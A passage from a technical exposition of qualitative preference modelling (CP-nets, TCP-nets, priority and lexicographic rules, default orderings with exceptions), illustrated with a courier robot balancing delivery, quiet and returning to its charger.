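The merged graph can't contain a cycle, because a cycle through two groups would have made them one group. Standard algorithms find the groups in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows.

Merging is harmless when the members of a group really are tied. A reader asked Armstrong about someone who holds that w₁ < w₂ < w₃ < w₁, with each world strictly better than the one before. Armstrong answered that no preorder can contain such a cycle. At most it can have w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ w₃ ≤ w₁, and the three worlds then merge into one point. Another reader agreed that the three worlds come out equal. The mathematics is correct, but the merged graph shows indifference where the person had stated contradictory strict preferences.

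Merging can destroy a lot of information. Goldsmith and colleagues, who call the merged groups "dominance classes", give an example that fits the courier. It uses the contradictory tables for D and R described earlier, in which delivery is better when the robot is away and worse when it is at its charger, and adds one row for Q, in which quiet is better if the parcel has arrived and the robot is back. The four quiet outcomes then form one cycle and the four noisy outcomes form another, so the merged graph has two nodes and a single arrow, from quiet to noisy. It keeps none of the designers' preferences about delivery and return. Their row about quiet compared only 111 with 101, but the merged graph ranks all 16 pairs of a quiet and a noisy outcome.

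The merged graph always has at least one node with nothing above it, so a program can always find something to choose. But in this example, the top node contains all four quiet outcomes, including the one where the robot sits at its charger with the parcel undelivered. Goldsmith and colleagues call such outcomes only "weakly" non-dominated, because the outcomes that are better than them are also worse than them.

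Before merging a group, a designer should therefore check whany arrow inside it stands for a strict preference. A complete ordering can accommodate a cycle of ties by placing all its members at the same level, but it can't accommodate a cycle with even one strict preference, because the other arrows imply that the worse outcome is at least as good as the better one. Such a contradiction may come from a default that still applies alongside its exception, and the designer has to correct a statement instead of merging the nodes. In a CP-net whose tables contain no ties, every arrow is strict, so any cycle of outcomes is a contradiction.

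A cycle in the dependency graph need not create a cycle of outcomes. For the diner who matches the wine to the dish and the dish to the wine, the two variables depend on each other, but the outcomes form no cycle, so there are none to merge.

### When the graph is too large to draw

With n yes/no variables, there are 2ⁿ outcomes, and each has n neighbours that differ from it in one variable. Each flip arrow joins two neighbours, so there are n·2ⁿ⁻¹ arrows. The dependency graph grows much more slowly as n increases.

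| Variables | Outcomes | Flip arrows | Most dependency arrows possible without a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 80 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 45 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 | 190 |

A graph of all the outcomes can be hard to read even with only four variables. Laing draws an air passenger's preferences over the length of the flight, the time of year, the class of seat and whether to pay for wi-fi. Class has three values and the others have two each, which gives 24 outcomes and 60 arrows. Laing had to print the redundant arrows in pale blue so that readers could follow the rest. The dependency graph for the same preferences has four nodes and three arrows.

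For most purposes, the dependency graph with each table written beside its node is the best drawing of a large model, because it contains everything the designers entered and fits on a page.

If the dependency graph has unconnected parts, the designers can draw a separate preference graph for each part. The courier's net splits into Q, whose graph has two nodes, and D and R together, whose graph has four. The separate graphs keep all the information, because one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when it is at least as good in every part. Twenty variables in four unconnected groups of five need four graphs of 32 nodes each, instead of one graph with more than a million.

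The designers can also divide the drawing by context. Suppose the courier's preferences depend on a fourth variable, whether a meeting is in progress. There are now 16 outcomes. The robot can't choose whether there is a meeting, and the designers don't need to rank having a meeting against not having one. They can draw one cube for when a meeting is in progress and another for when it isn't, with no arrows between them.

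Comparing two outcomes may require only a single path through the preference graph. Santhanam and colleagues' program, CRISNER, uses a model checker, a type of software that searches the possible states of a system. It treats outcomes as states and improving flips as the steps between them, and it expands the graph only as far as needed to compare the two outcomes. It can then produce the sequence of flips that proves one outcome better than the other, and a designer can draw that sequence without the rest of the graph.

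When the agent has to choose, the designers can draw just the available outcomes. Suppose the courier can achieve only a noisy delivery with a return (101), a quiet failure away from the charger (010), or a noisy failure away from the charger (000). The drawing has three nodes, with lines from 101 and 010 down to 000. Both upper outcomes are undominated.

Erasing the unavailable outcomes from an existing Hasse diagram can give the wrong result. If the robot must end up at its charger, only 111, 101, 011 and 001 are available. The path between 111 and 011 went through 110 and 010, so erasing the other four outcomes makes 111 and 011 look incomparable, although 111 is better. The safe method is to draw a line between two available outcomes whenever the full graph has a path between them, and then remove the redundant lines.

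## From an ordering of goals to an ordering of outcomes

A designer who ranks delivery above quiet has ranked two goals, but the robot has to choose between outcomes. Several rules turn a ranking of goals into a ranking of outcomes, and they can rank the same two outcomes differently. They differ mainly in what a higher goal can outweigh: nothing, one lower goal, a named group of them, or all of them together.

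### Goals without priorities

Wellman and Doyle give the weakest rule. They define a goal as a condition that is at least as good as its absence, all else being equal. Under their rule, one outcome is at least as good as another if it achieves every goal the other achieves and the two agree about everything that isn't a goal. A goal can make no difference in some circumstances, as quiet might in an empty building, but it can never make things worse. By contrast, a row in a CP-net requires a strict preference in every case it covers.

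The courier has two goals in this sense, D and Q, while R belongs to "everything else". When the robot is at its charger, 111 is best, 001 is worst, and 101 and 011 are between them. The four outcomes with the robot away are ordered the same way. Each group of four has six pairs, and the goals rank five of them, so they rank 10 of the courier's 28 pairs in total. Adding the CP-net's two conditional rows for R raises the total to 22.

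The unranked pair in each group, a noisy delivery and a quiet failure, matters most. Doyle and colleagues proved that goals alone cannot settle such a conflict. If each of two outcomes achieves a goal that the other misses, some ordering that respects all the goals ranks the first outcome higher, and another ranks the second higher. One can show this by giving each goal a positive weight and scoring an outcome by the total weight of the goals it achieves. Every such scoring ranks achieving a goal above missing it, all else being equal. If delivery weighs 2 and quiet weighs 1, the noisy delivery scores higher than the quiet failure, and swapping the weights reverses their order.

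An agent could pick either outcome and call it optimal, but the person it works for may have a preference that is missing from the model. *Generating Plans for Qualitative Goal Preferences* therefore recommends that a planning agent show people the sets of goals that might be best and ask them to choose. The designers can also settle the conflict in advance by stating a priority.

### Priority between two goals

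Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2006), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, added priorities to CP-nets. They called the result a TCP-net, short for "tradeoffs-enhanced CP-net". Take two variables X and Y, neither of which affects the preference over the other. X has priority over Y, written X ▷ Y, if

xyw ≻ x′y′w

for every assignment w to the remaining variables, every pair of values with x better than x′ given w, and all values y and y′ of Y. In other words, a better value of X is worth any change in Y, as long as nothing else changes. For yes/no goals, this matches Doyle and colleagues' reading of "p over q", with everything else held equal.

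For the courier, D ▷ Q adds one comparison for each value of R:

- at the charger: 101 ≻ 011
- away: 100 ≻ 010

The second comparison would have been enough, because the tables already give 101 ≻ 100 and 010 ≻ 011, so

101 ≻ 100 ≻ 010 ≻ 011.

This chain settles four of the six pairs that the CP-net left open. The other two, 101/110 and 000/011, remain incomparable, and the Hasse diagram becomes

```
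     111
    /   \
  101   110
    \   /
     100
      |
     010
    /   \
  000   011
    \   /
     001
```

The worst delivery is now above the best failure. In each open pair, the two outcomes agree about the delivery, but one is quiet while the other has the robot in the right place. If the designers add Q ▷ R, they get 110 ≻ 101 and 011 ≻ 000, and every pair is ranked. The number of complete orderings that fit their statements falls from 14 to 4 with the first priority and from 4 to 1 with the second. (Two of the four would need a priority between Q and R that changes with the delivery, and the next section covers priorities that depend on circumstances.)

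The designers don't need to state that D has priority over R, because a parent already outranks its children.

An ordinary improving flip changes one variable, but priorities also allow flips that change two, such as the step from 010 to 100, which improves D and worsens Q. Brafman and colleagues proved that chains of these two kinds of flip produce exactly the comparisons that hold in every ordering satisfying the statements.

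Stating priorities carelessly can produce a contradiction. Suppose the courier's designers decide that quiet has priority over delivery, and that the robot's location has priority over quiet. Each statement is consistent with the tables, but together they give

011 ≻ 101 ≻ 110 ≻ 010 ≻ 011.

The first comparison comes from Q ▷ D, the second from R ▷ Q, and the last two from the tables for D and R. We can see the problem in the graph without working out the comparisons, because the priority arrows run from R to Q and from Q to D, and the dependency arrow runs from D back to R, completing a cycle. Brafman and colleagues proved that a net with fixed priorities always has a satisfying ordering if its priority and dependency arrows together contain no cycle.

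A priority matters only when something rules out the best outcome. The forward sweep finds that outcome, 111, without using priorities. In Brafman and colleagues' example, a man prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones, so a black suit is best. But his only clean clothes are a black velvet jacket, white velvet trousers, a white silk jacket and black silk trousers, and he may not mix velvet and silk. The CP-net doesn't rank the two outfits he can wear, but if the jacket has priority over the trousers, the black jacket with white trousers is better.

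### One lower goal or several

In the courier's net, D ▷ Q ranks every outcome with delivery above every outcome without it, but this result depends partly on the arrow from D to R. Suppose instead that the designers want the robot back at its charger whether or not it has delivered the parcel, so that D, Q and R are independent goals. D ▷ Q still gives 101 ≻ 011 and 100 ≻ 010, but 100 (delivery only) and 011 (quiet and return) are now incomparable.

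Adding D ▷ R and Q ▷ R still leaves 100 and 011 incomparable. Each worsening step either removes an achieved goal or replaces it with a less important one, so the number of achieved goals never rises and no chain of steps leads from 100 to 011. No chain leads from 011 to 100 either, because a worsening step never adds the most important goal.

*Conditional Importance Networks* (Bouveret, Endriss and Lang, 2009) gives a simple test for this situation. The paper covers preferences over sets of goods, where having more is always better, but the same mathematics applies to independent goals. If two different outcomes achieve the same number of goals, the first is better exactly when each goal that only the second achieves can be paired with a more important goal that only the first achieves. Each goal can be used in only one pair, so delivery can be paired with quiet or with return, but not with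 both. The test also works when the first outcome achieves more goals, since any left over can only help it.

Weights also explain the result. The priorities D ▷ Q and Q ▷ R mean only that the weights get smaller from D to Q to R. If the weights are 4, 3 and 2, quiet and return together beat delivery by 5 to 4, but if they are 4, 2 and 1, delivery wins by 4 to 3. Both sets of weights fit the priorities, so the priorities don't decide this pair of outcomes. It is the only undecided pair of the 28 when the designers put three independent goals in order of priority. With four goals, 10 of the 120 pairs are undecided.

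To close the gap, the designers can use a stronger kind of statement from Wilson (2004), in *Extending CP-Nets with Stronger Conditional Preference Statements*. It has the form "given u, x is better than x′, regardless of W", where W is a set of other variables. It means that

tuxw ≻ tux′w′

for all assignments w and w′ to W, and every assignment t to the variables that the statement doesn't mention. The variables in t still have to be equal, but those in W can take any values on either side.

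The larger W is, the stronger the statement. If W is empty, the statement is an ordinary row of a CP-net, and if W contains one variable, the statement works like a priority. "D regardless of Q and R" puts each of the four deliveries above each of the four failures, so it ranks 100 above 011. The separate statements "D regardless of Q" and "D regardless of R" together don't imply this, since each holds one of the lower goals fixed. In the courier's original net, "D regardless of Q and R" adds nothing to D ▷ Q, which already puts every delivery above every failure.

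Naming the variables also avoids the contradictions that arise when every goal is absolute. "D regardless of Q and R" ranks a noisy delivery above a quiet failure, while "Q regardless of D and R" ranks them the other way. "Q regardless of R" is compatible with the first statement because it compares only outcomes that have the same delivery result. Wilson's language includes CP-nets as a special case and keeps some of their advantages, such as simple conditions that guarantee consistency and an efficient way to find the best outcome when those conditions hold. *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2022), described in a later section, uses extended CP-nets in agent programs.

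Bouveret and colleagues offer a more selective alternative, in which a statement compares one set of goals with another. If the courier also had a clean floor as a goal, its designers could state that delivery outweighs any two of the three lesser goals, but that all three together outweigh delivery. These statements are consistent, since a weight of 5 for delivery and 2 for each lesser goal satisfies them. Pairwise priorities can't express them, and neither can a rule that lets delivery outweigh everything below it. However, the designers may have to write many statements. Bouveret and colleagues show that their language can express every strict ordering in which achieving an additional goal is always better, but for an arbitrary ordering, their construction uses a separate statement for nearly every comparison.

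### Strict ranking

A strict ranking, also called a lexicographic ordering, orders outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. The designers rank the goals by importance, and the most important goal on which two outcomes differ determines which outcome is better. *Conditional lexicographic orders in constraint satisfaction problems* (2009) describes the same rule for variables with many values, where a change in one variable matters more than any change in a less important one.

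With three independent goals in the order D, Q, R, the outcomes come out in the order of binary numbers:

111 ≻ 110 ≻ 101 ≻ 100 ≻ 011 ≻ 010 ≻ 001 ≻ 000.

Weights of 4, 2 and 1 give the same order. In general, a strict ranking corresponds to weights in which each goal weighs more than all the lower goals combined. Pairwise priorities require only that each goal weigh more than the next one down.

For the original courier, whose preference about R depends on D, the strict ranking gives

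111 ≻ 110 ≻ 101 ≻ 100 ≻ 010 ≻ 011 ≻ 000 ≻ 001.

This is also the order that D ▷ Q and Q ▷ R produced. Pairwise priority and strict ranking give the same order here, again because D is a parent of R.

### Combining ranks and counts

*Qualitative multi-criteria preference representation and reasoning* (Visser, 2012) presents a framework called Qualitative Preference Systems, developed as part of a project to build software that advises people in negotiations. A Qualitative Preference System arranges criteria in a tree. The simplest criterion is a goal, a yes/no variable that is better true than false. Each branch of the tree combines the criteria below it by either strict ranking or counting.

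A lexicographic branch uses priorities, which may leave some criteria unranked against each other. When the criteria are goals, one outcome is at least as good as another if, for each goal that only the second achieves, there is a higher-priority goal that only the first achieves. The same high-priority goal can overrule several lower ones, unlike in Bouveret and colleagues' test. "D above Q" and "D above R" therefore put 100 above 011 in Visser's framework, but do not settle the order of these outcomes in a TCP-net. The rule reduces to Wellman and Doyle's if the branch has no priorities, and gives a strict ranking if the goals are completely ordered.

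The other kind of branch treats its goals as equally important and counts how many an outcome achieves. Designers can combine the two by ranking groups of goals and counting within each group. With D in the first group and Q and R in the second, 110 and 101 tie, because each achieves D and one goal from the second group.

The table compares the rules for three independent goals. Each entry is the better outcome, and "open" means that the two are incomparable.

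| Rule | 100 or 010? | 100 or 011? | 110 or 101? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals without priorities | open | open | open |
| D ▷ Q | 100 | open | open |
| D ▷ Q and Q ▷ R | 100 | open | 110 |
| D regardless of Q and R | 100 | 100 | open |
| Strict ranking D, Q, R | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Count all three goals | tie | 011 | tie |
| D first, then count Q and R | 100 | 100 | tie |

Counting works for goals but can fail for criteria with more than two values. Suppose one criterion ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two criteria to one, so the result isn't transitive. Counting achieved goals can't produce such a cycle because it gives each outcome a single whole number and compares those numbers.

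Visser supports the lexicographic rule with a theorem by Andréka and colleagues, who showed that it is the only way to combine arbitrary preference relations that meets four conditions. The result must be transitive if the inputs are, and it must depend only on the preferences being combined. The comparison of two outcomes must not depend on which others are available. If one outcome ranks above another on some criteria and ties with it on the rest, it must rank higher overall. The theorem is a good argument for strict priority among criteria in general, but a weaker one for goals, because counting also meets these conditions when every criterion is a goal, as Visser observes.

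### Expressing a CP-net through goals

In *A Framework for Qualitative Multi-Criteria Preferences*, Visser, Aydoğan and colleagues (2012) claim that their framework can represent CP-nets through an "order preserving embedding". The translation turns each variable's table into a criterion and gives every parent's criterion priority over its child's. Priorities are transitive, so a variable's criterion also has priority over those of its grandchildren. A further step replaces any criterion that has finitely many values with one goal per value and adds priorities that preserve the values' order.

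Visser proved that the translation preserves every comparison in a CP-net without cycles, but it can also add comparisons. In the dinner example, the CP-net does not rank a dinner of meat, vegetable soup and white wine against one of fish, vegetable soup and red wine. The translation ranks the meat dinner higher, because the main course has priority over both the soup and the wine. Someone who finds it odd that a CP-net's built-in priority isn't transitive may welcome this result, but the diner never made that judgement. Visser's thesis therefore calls the new ordering an "approximation" of the old one.

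The translation adds nothing for the courier. The courier's designers can use a simple version with three goals: D, Q and "the robot is in the right place", meaning at its charger after a delivery and away from it otherwise. If D has priority over the third goal and Q is unranked, the lexicographic rule gives the same 22 comparisons as the CP-net. If D also has priority over Q, the rule gives the same 26 comparisons as the TCP-net.

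Visser prefers goals like "in the right place" because they state the reason for a conditional preference. In an example from the thesis, Anne wants to go on holiday with Juan if she goes to Barcelona and with Mario if she goes to Rome, because she wants a companion who speaks the language. Once the model includes that goal, adding a new city or friend requires only facts about languages, whereas a table of conditional preferences would need more rows.

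Some orderings make sense only in terms of such a goal. A wife prefers the theatre and her husband prefers football, but both would rather go out together than apart. For the wife, both going to the theatre is best, then both going to football, then each going to their own favourite, and each going to the other's favourite is worst. A CP-net can't express this whole ordering, because each flip changes only one person's choice, so getting from football together to the theatre together means passing through an evening apart, which is worse than either. A strict ranking expresses it exactly, with "together" as the first goal and "wife at the theatre" as the second. Doyle and colleagues used an ordering of the same form in 1991 to warn planners about breaking a goal into parts. "Both at the theatre" is a goal for the wife, but neither "wife at the theatre" nor "husband at the theatre" is a goal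 by itself.

The choice of variables also affects which outcomes a priority compares. With R as a variable, D ▷ Q directly compares 100 with 010, because the robot is away in both. If the designers replace R with "in the right place", the same two outcomes differ in all three variables, because being away is right before a delivery and wrong after one, and a TCP-net's priority no longer compares them. Wellman and Doyle stressed that whether a condition counts as a goal also depends on how the modeller divides outcomes into variables.

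### When a strict ranking is too strong

A strict ranking of goals is convenient because it lets us compare any two outcomes, but it also means that one high goal outweighs any number of lower ones. If the courier had twenty goals and delivery ranked first, it would make the delivery even if that meant failing at the other nineteen. If the goals are independent, the designers can check whether they accept this by comparing each goal alone with all the lower goals together, which takes only nineteen checks for twenty goals. If they choose the single goal every time, whatever happens to the higher goals, all the other comparisons in the strict ranking follow.

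Variables with many values make the problem worse. Suppose the designers replace "delivered" with the arrival time in seconds and rank it above quiet. Arriving one second sooner would then justify any amount of noise. Since two routes rarely take exactly the same time, quiet would almost never affect the choice. A TCP-net's priority has the same defect, because even the smallest improvement in the higher variable outweighs the largest loss in the lower one. Brafman and colleagues give the example of a traveller who would accept a slightly worse airline, but not a much worse airline, for a better departure time.

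They suggest merging the two variables and ranking the combinations. If the courier can be quiet, fairly noisy or very noisy, its designers might choose this order, all else being equal:

1. delivered, quiet
2. delivered, fairly noisy
3. not delivered, quiet
4. delivered, very noisy
5. not delivered, fairly noisy
6. not delivered, very noisy

Delivery is still better than non-delivery at any given noise level, but it no longer justifies being very noisy. As before, merging is practical only when there are few combinations to rank.

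Visser instead turns a many-valued variable into several goals with thresholds. The designers could put "delivered within ten minutes" first, "quiet" second and "delivered within five minutes" third. The robot would then make noise if it had to in order to deliver within ten minutes, but not to deliver within five. Designers can also count how many threshold goals an outcome meets instead of ranking the goals. In one of Visser's examples, a cheap two-star hotel, a mid-priced three-star hotel and an expensive four-star hotel tie as value for money, because each extra star makes up for one step in price. If all the variables share the same scale and each step has its own goal, counting is equivalent to adding up scores, so the designers have assumed that every step is worth the same, even without using a utility function.

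There is some evidence that people use both ranking and counting. Visser describes an experiment in which Bonnefon and colleagues compared people's choices with the predictions of eight rules for weighing pros and cons. The most accurate rule was to count the considerations on each side at the highest level of importance, and go down to the next level only if the counts were equal. This supports strict priority between levels but not within them. If designers can't say which of several lesser goals matters more, they may therefore do better to give them the same rank and count them than to force them into a strict order.

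## Setting a default ordering and its exceptions

The courier robot's designers rank delivery above quiet, but they would want the opposite while people are meeting beside the corridor. They can write one ranking for general use and list the situations that need a different one, which takes less work than writing a separate ranking for every situation the robot might encounter.

### The model

The model has four parts:

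1. a finite set of goal variables, each with a preference table like those in a CP-net
2. a default ordering, which is a preorder that ranks the goals by priority
3. a list of exceptions (c₁, ≽₁), …, (cₖ, ≽ₖ), each of which pairs a context with a conditional preorder of the same goals
4. a selection rule, which picks the ordering in force in each situation

Under a simple selection rule, the agent uses the default ordering when none of the exceptions' contexts hold. When one or more hold, it instead uses the ordering from the exception with the most specific of those contexts. Context c is more specific than context c′ if c′ holds whenever c does, but c doesn't always hold when c′ does. The default can then go in the list of exceptions with the context "always", which is less specific than any other.

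The courier's default puts D above Q and doesn't rank Q against R. Its only exception, for the context "a meeting is in progress", puts Q above D. The rule selects an ordering of goals, which the designers must then turn into an ordering of outcomes. Here they use the pairwise priorities of TCP-nets, so "D above Q" means D ▷ Q.

The model combines older ideas. The conditional tables come from the CP-nets of Boutilier and colleagues, and priorities that vary with circumstances come from the TCP-nets of Brafman and colleagues. The idea that a specific rule overrides a general one comes from research on default reasoning, which studies how to draw conclusions from rules that have exceptions. *Specifying and Reasoning about Contextual Preferences in the Goal-oriented Requirements Modelling* (2019) describes a similar tool from software engineering, a "preference catalogue" in which each entry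 has a context and a score for how much something matters in that context. Unlike the default ordering and its exceptions, the catalogue needs numbers. Armstrong's partial preferences are also related. A footnote in *Toy model piece #4* compares one of them, a preference about population size with everything else held constant, to a CP-net.

### Why an unconditional statement is not a default

An unconditional statement in a CP-net or TCP-net holds, by definition, for every assignment to the other variables. Suppose the designers add a variable M for "a meeting is in progress". D ▷ Q applies whether or not M is true, so "during a meeting, Q ▷ D" contradicts it.

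If the exception replaces the default during a meeting, there is no contradiction. Q ▷ D gives 011 ≻ 101 and 010 ≻ 100. The first of these puts the worst quiet outcome above the best noisy one, so the courier's two sequences join into a single chain:

111 ≻ 110 ≻ 010 ≻ 011 ≻ 101 ≻ 100 ≻ 000 ≻ 001.

This order is total, whereas D ▷ Q leaves two pairs open.

If both statements stay in force during a meeting, they produce a cycle:

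101 ≻ 100 ≻ 010 ≻ 011 ≻ 101.

The default gives 100 ≻ 010, the exception gives 011 ≻ 101, and the table for R gives the other two comparisons. Merging the cycle into one node leaves

111 ≻ 110 ≻ {101, 100, 010, 011} ≻ 000 ≻ 001.

The four outcomes in the middle now appear to tie, although the designers have a strict preference between any two of them. The false tie also removes preferences unrelated to the conflict. For example, it no longer matters whether the robot returns to its charger after a noisy delivery.

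The contradiction can even affect comparisons between outcomes without a meeting, depending on how "better" is defined. Under one definition, an outcome is better than another if every ordering that satisfies the net ranks it higher. No ordering satisfies a contradictory net, so every comparison holds vacuously. Under the other definition, an outcome is better if a chain of improving flips leads to it from the other outcome, and the contradiction then affects only outcomes with a meeting.

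Exceptions to a single table cause the same trouble. Suppose the designers say that quiet is always better than noise, then add that noise is better when someone is about to walk into the robot. When that happens, the table for Q ranks quiet above noise and noise above quiet. *Logical conditional preference theories* (Cornelio, Loreggia and Saraswat, 2015) describes generalised CP-nets, which permit such "locally inconsistent" tables. The designers can then write down both statements, but they still have to resolve the conflict.

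### Adding an "otherwise" row

One remedy is to restrict the default to the circumstances that the exceptions don't cover. Brafman and colleagues give the example of a traveller who cares more about the length of a journey than about the airline if she has to give a talk the next day, and otherwise cares more about the airline. A TCP-net can express this with a conditional priority, written X ▷_z Y, which works like X ▷ Y but compares only outcomes in which the condition z holds. The net stores these priorities in a table for each pair of variables whose priority varies. The courier's table has two rows:

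| Context | Priority |
|---|---|
| a meeting is in progress | Q ▷ D |
| otherwise | D ▷ Q |

The two rows never apply together, so they can't contradict each other.

However, someone has to work out which cases "otherwise" covers. Cornelio and colleagues translate Wilson's example of a traveller who would rather fly than drive, unless she goes to Manchester later in the year, when the weather will be warmer and a car would be useful for touring. Their two rules are that flying is better if she travels now or goes to Oxford, and that driving is better if she travels later and goes to Manchester. The first condition is the negation of the second.

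Exceptions can have exceptions. In *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, Boutilier (1994) describes a supplier that generally prefers to deliver parts within 24 hours, but not to customers whose accounts are past due, unless the customer is important. The full rule is that fast delivery is better if the account is not past due or the customer is important. For every new exception, a designer has to edit conditions already in the table, and missing one creates a contradiction. A table with a row for every combination of ten yes/no contexts would have 1,024 rows. Designers can avoid this work by keeping a short list of exceptions and having a program find where each one applies.

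### Letting the more specific context win

In *Preference Queries over Taxonomic Domains*, Ciaccia, Martinenghi and Torlone (2025) make the rule precise for database searches. Their example is a customer who prefers white wine to red, but prefers Amarone, a red, to white. One statement is more specific than another if every comparison it makes reverses one made by the other, but not vice versa. Deleting the reversed comparisons from the more general statement resolves the conflict, so that the customer prefers white wine to any red except Amarone. On a list of six wines, the two original statements leave five undominated, and the corrected ones leave three.

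For the courier, D ▷ Q covers four comparisons when M is included, two with a meeting and two without. The exception is more specific because it covers only the two with a meeting, which it reverses. Deleting those two from the default gives the same result as the "otherwise" row. The rule can't settle a direct contradiction, such as "white is better than red" and "red is better than white", because neither statement is more specific.

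*David Poole's Specificity Revised* (2013), a paper on arguments in logic programming, gives two basic requirements for any definition of "more specific". The relation must be transitive, and combining more specific items must give a more specific result, just as a square inside a circle is more specific than a rectangle inside an ellipse. Comparing contexts by whether one implies the other meets both requirements, provided that "more specific" in the second means "at least as specific". For example, "board meeting" implies "meeting" and "Monday" implies "weekday", so "board meeting on a Monday" implies "meeting on a weekday".

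A harder problem is that a deleted comparison can return through transitivity. In an example from Ciaccia and colleagues, a general statement makes every autumn date at least as good as every September date, but a more specific one makes 10 September at least as good as 10 October. The rule therefore deletes the general statement's implication that 10 October is at least as good as 10 September. But 30 September is both an autumn date and a September date, so the general statement still makes 10 October at least as good as 30 September, and 30 September at least as good as 10 September. By transitivity, 10 October is again at least as good as 10 September.

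Ciaccia and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee both transitivity and freedom from such conflicts. They studied sequences of two operations, adding the comparisons that follow by transitivity and deleting those that a more specific statement reverses. Only two sequences guarantee transitivity while keeping the remaining conflicts to a minimum. One adds, deletes and adds again, and the other deletes, adds, deletes and adds again. The two sequences can lead to different recommendations, and in the worst case the number of items on which they differ grows in proportion to the length of the list.

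The courier's designers can run into this problem if they store their default as a finished list of outcomes. Suppose the list is

111 ≻ 110 ≻ 101 ≻ 100 ≻ 010 ≻ 011 ≻ 000 ≻ 001,

and during a meeting the program deletes only the two comparisons that the exception reverses, 101 ≻ 011 and 100 ≻ 010. The list still contains 101 ≻ 010 and 010 ≻ 011. Adding 011 ≻ 101 from the exception completes a cycle. The comparison 101 ≻ 010 followed from D ▷ Q and should have gone with it. It is therefore safer to select the priorities first and derive the ordering of outcomes afterwards.

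### Preferences about the best cases

In 1994, Craig Boutilier, who later helped develop CP-nets, proposed a different approach, a logic that ranks possible worlds (complete descriptions of how things could be) in a total preorder. The formula I(B|A), read "ideally B, given A", means that B is true in all the most preferred of the worlds where A is true. I(B) means that B is true in all the most preferred worlds overall.

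In this logic, a specific preference can override a general one without contradicting it. Someone may prefer coffee in general, tea if the coffee urn is empty and coffee would be delayed, and coffee despite the delay if it is late at night. The first preference describes only the best worlds overall, so the person can drink something else in the best worlds where the urn is empty.

To express the courier's priorities, let X mean that the robot achieves exactly one of delivery and quiet. The default is I(D|X), and the exception is I(Q|X and M). These statements are consistent, but as a side effect they imply that the best X-worlds contain no meeting. By the default, all the best X-worlds contain a delivery. If one of them also contained a meeting, it would be among the best worlds with both X and M, so the exception would require it to be quiet. But an X-world can't have both delivery and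 quiet.

Boutilier similarly concludes that someone who would rather not carry an umbrella, but wants one when it rains, prefers dry weather. That seems reasonable for rain, but the courier's designers never said that they would prefer the meeting not to happen. The conclusion is harmless as long as the robot can't affect meetings, but a robot that could interrupt one might treat the conclusion as a reason to do so. The default-plus-exceptions model avoids this problem because it never compares outcomes across contexts.

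Statements about the best cases are also weak. Suppose blemished parts should ideally be painted, and one blemished part is bound for a certain warehouse. The logic doesn't imply that this part should be painted, because the warehouse might be an unstated exception. Boutilier solves this with System Z, a method from default reasoning that ranks every world as high as the stated preferences allow, so the part should still be painted regardless of the warehouse.

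Given only I(D) and I(Q), System Z ranks quiet deliveries highest and puts all other outcomes in a single class below. Once the corridor is noisy, the robot therefore has no reason to deliver the parcel, a problem Boutilier acknowledges. The courier's CP-net avoids this because its row for D compares delivery with no delivery at every noise level. Boutilier mentions modified versions of System Z that would restore the preference for delivery by counting broken rules.

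### All else being normal

Boutilier's "ideally" has the same logical properties as "normally" in default reasoning. "If A, then normally B" means that B holds in all the most normal worlds where A holds, so the only difference is whether the ordering ranks worlds by preference or by normality. Boutilier had already shown in 1993 that a logic of conditional preference is equivalent to several systems for default reasoning.

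Exceptions to a default ordering are related to the "all else being normal" reading of *ceteris paribus*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man prefers red wine to white, but not if the red is poisoned and the white isn't. If his preference holds "all else being equal", it doesn't cover this choice, because the two glasses differ in more than colour. If it holds "all else being normal", it doesn't apply here because the poison makes the circumstances abnormal.

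The courier's default uses both readings. D ▷ Q compares outcomes that are alike in every other respect ("all else being equal"), and it applies only when circumstances are normal ("all else being normal"). The list of exceptions defines what counts as abnormal, and these exceptions need not be rare. The designers could keep D above Q as the default even if meetings took up most of the day.

People often leave normal conditions unstated. Boutilier imagines someone who prefers to drive in the rain and doesn't want an umbrella when driving, but who still says "I want my umbrella if it's raining". These preferences are inconsistent if they are read as statements about the best rainy worlds. Boutilier explains that the speaker usually can't drive, and so means "if it's raining and I'm not driving". He calls this an expected preference, and represents such cases by adding a second ordering, which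 ranks worlds by how normal they are. The courier's exception may also leave a condition unstated. If the people in the meeting are waiting for the parcel, the designers may want the robot to deliver it despite the noise. They would then have to add a more specific exception.

Normality also matters because an agent may not know which context it is in. In another of Boutilier's examples, the sky is cloudy and clouds usually bring rain. An agent that considered only the best cloudy worlds would leave its umbrella at home, because it doesn't rain in those worlds. Boutilier therefore bases an agent's goals on what it should expect as well as what it knows. Likewise, if a closed door normally means a meeting is in progress, a robot that finds the door closed should apply the exception.

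### When two exceptions apply

The selection rule has no answer when two contexts hold and neither is more specific. To see what the designers can do, suppose they want the robot back at its charger whether or not the parcel has arrived, so that D, Q and R are independent goals. (With the original tables, no exception could put R above D, because a parent outranks its child.) They use a strict ranking and write three orderings:

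| Context | Goals, most important first |
|---|---|
| default | D, Q, R |
| a meeting is in progress | Q, D, R |
| the battery is nearly empty | R, D, Q |

During a meeting with a nearly empty battery, both exceptions apply, and their orderings are exact opposites.

The designers can keep full replacement by adding a fourth ordering for "meeting and nearly empty battery", which is more specific than either exception. Ten contexts have 1,013 combinations of two or more, but the designers need to cover only the combinations that can occur and have conflicting orderings. They can also rank the exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preference logic describes three basic ways to add a new priority to an existing set: above the others, below them, or alongside them with no ranking. If the battery exception ranks above the meeting exception, the robot uses R, D, Q.

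A more cautious method keeps only what all the applicable orderings share. The result is always a preorder, because if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C in every ordering, then A is at least as good as C in every ordering. The method can't create a cycle of strict preferences, but the orderings may share very little. The meeting and battery orderings share no priorities between goals, and without priorities, the three goals rank only 19 of the 28 pairs of outcomes.

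Comparing the orderings of outcomes is slightly better, because they agree on 20 pairs, including one extra, 011 ≻ 100. Each exception puts either Q or R first, so being quiet and returning to the charger is better than only delivering the parcel. But if the robot can either be quiet or return, but not both, the shared comparisons don't determine which it should choose.

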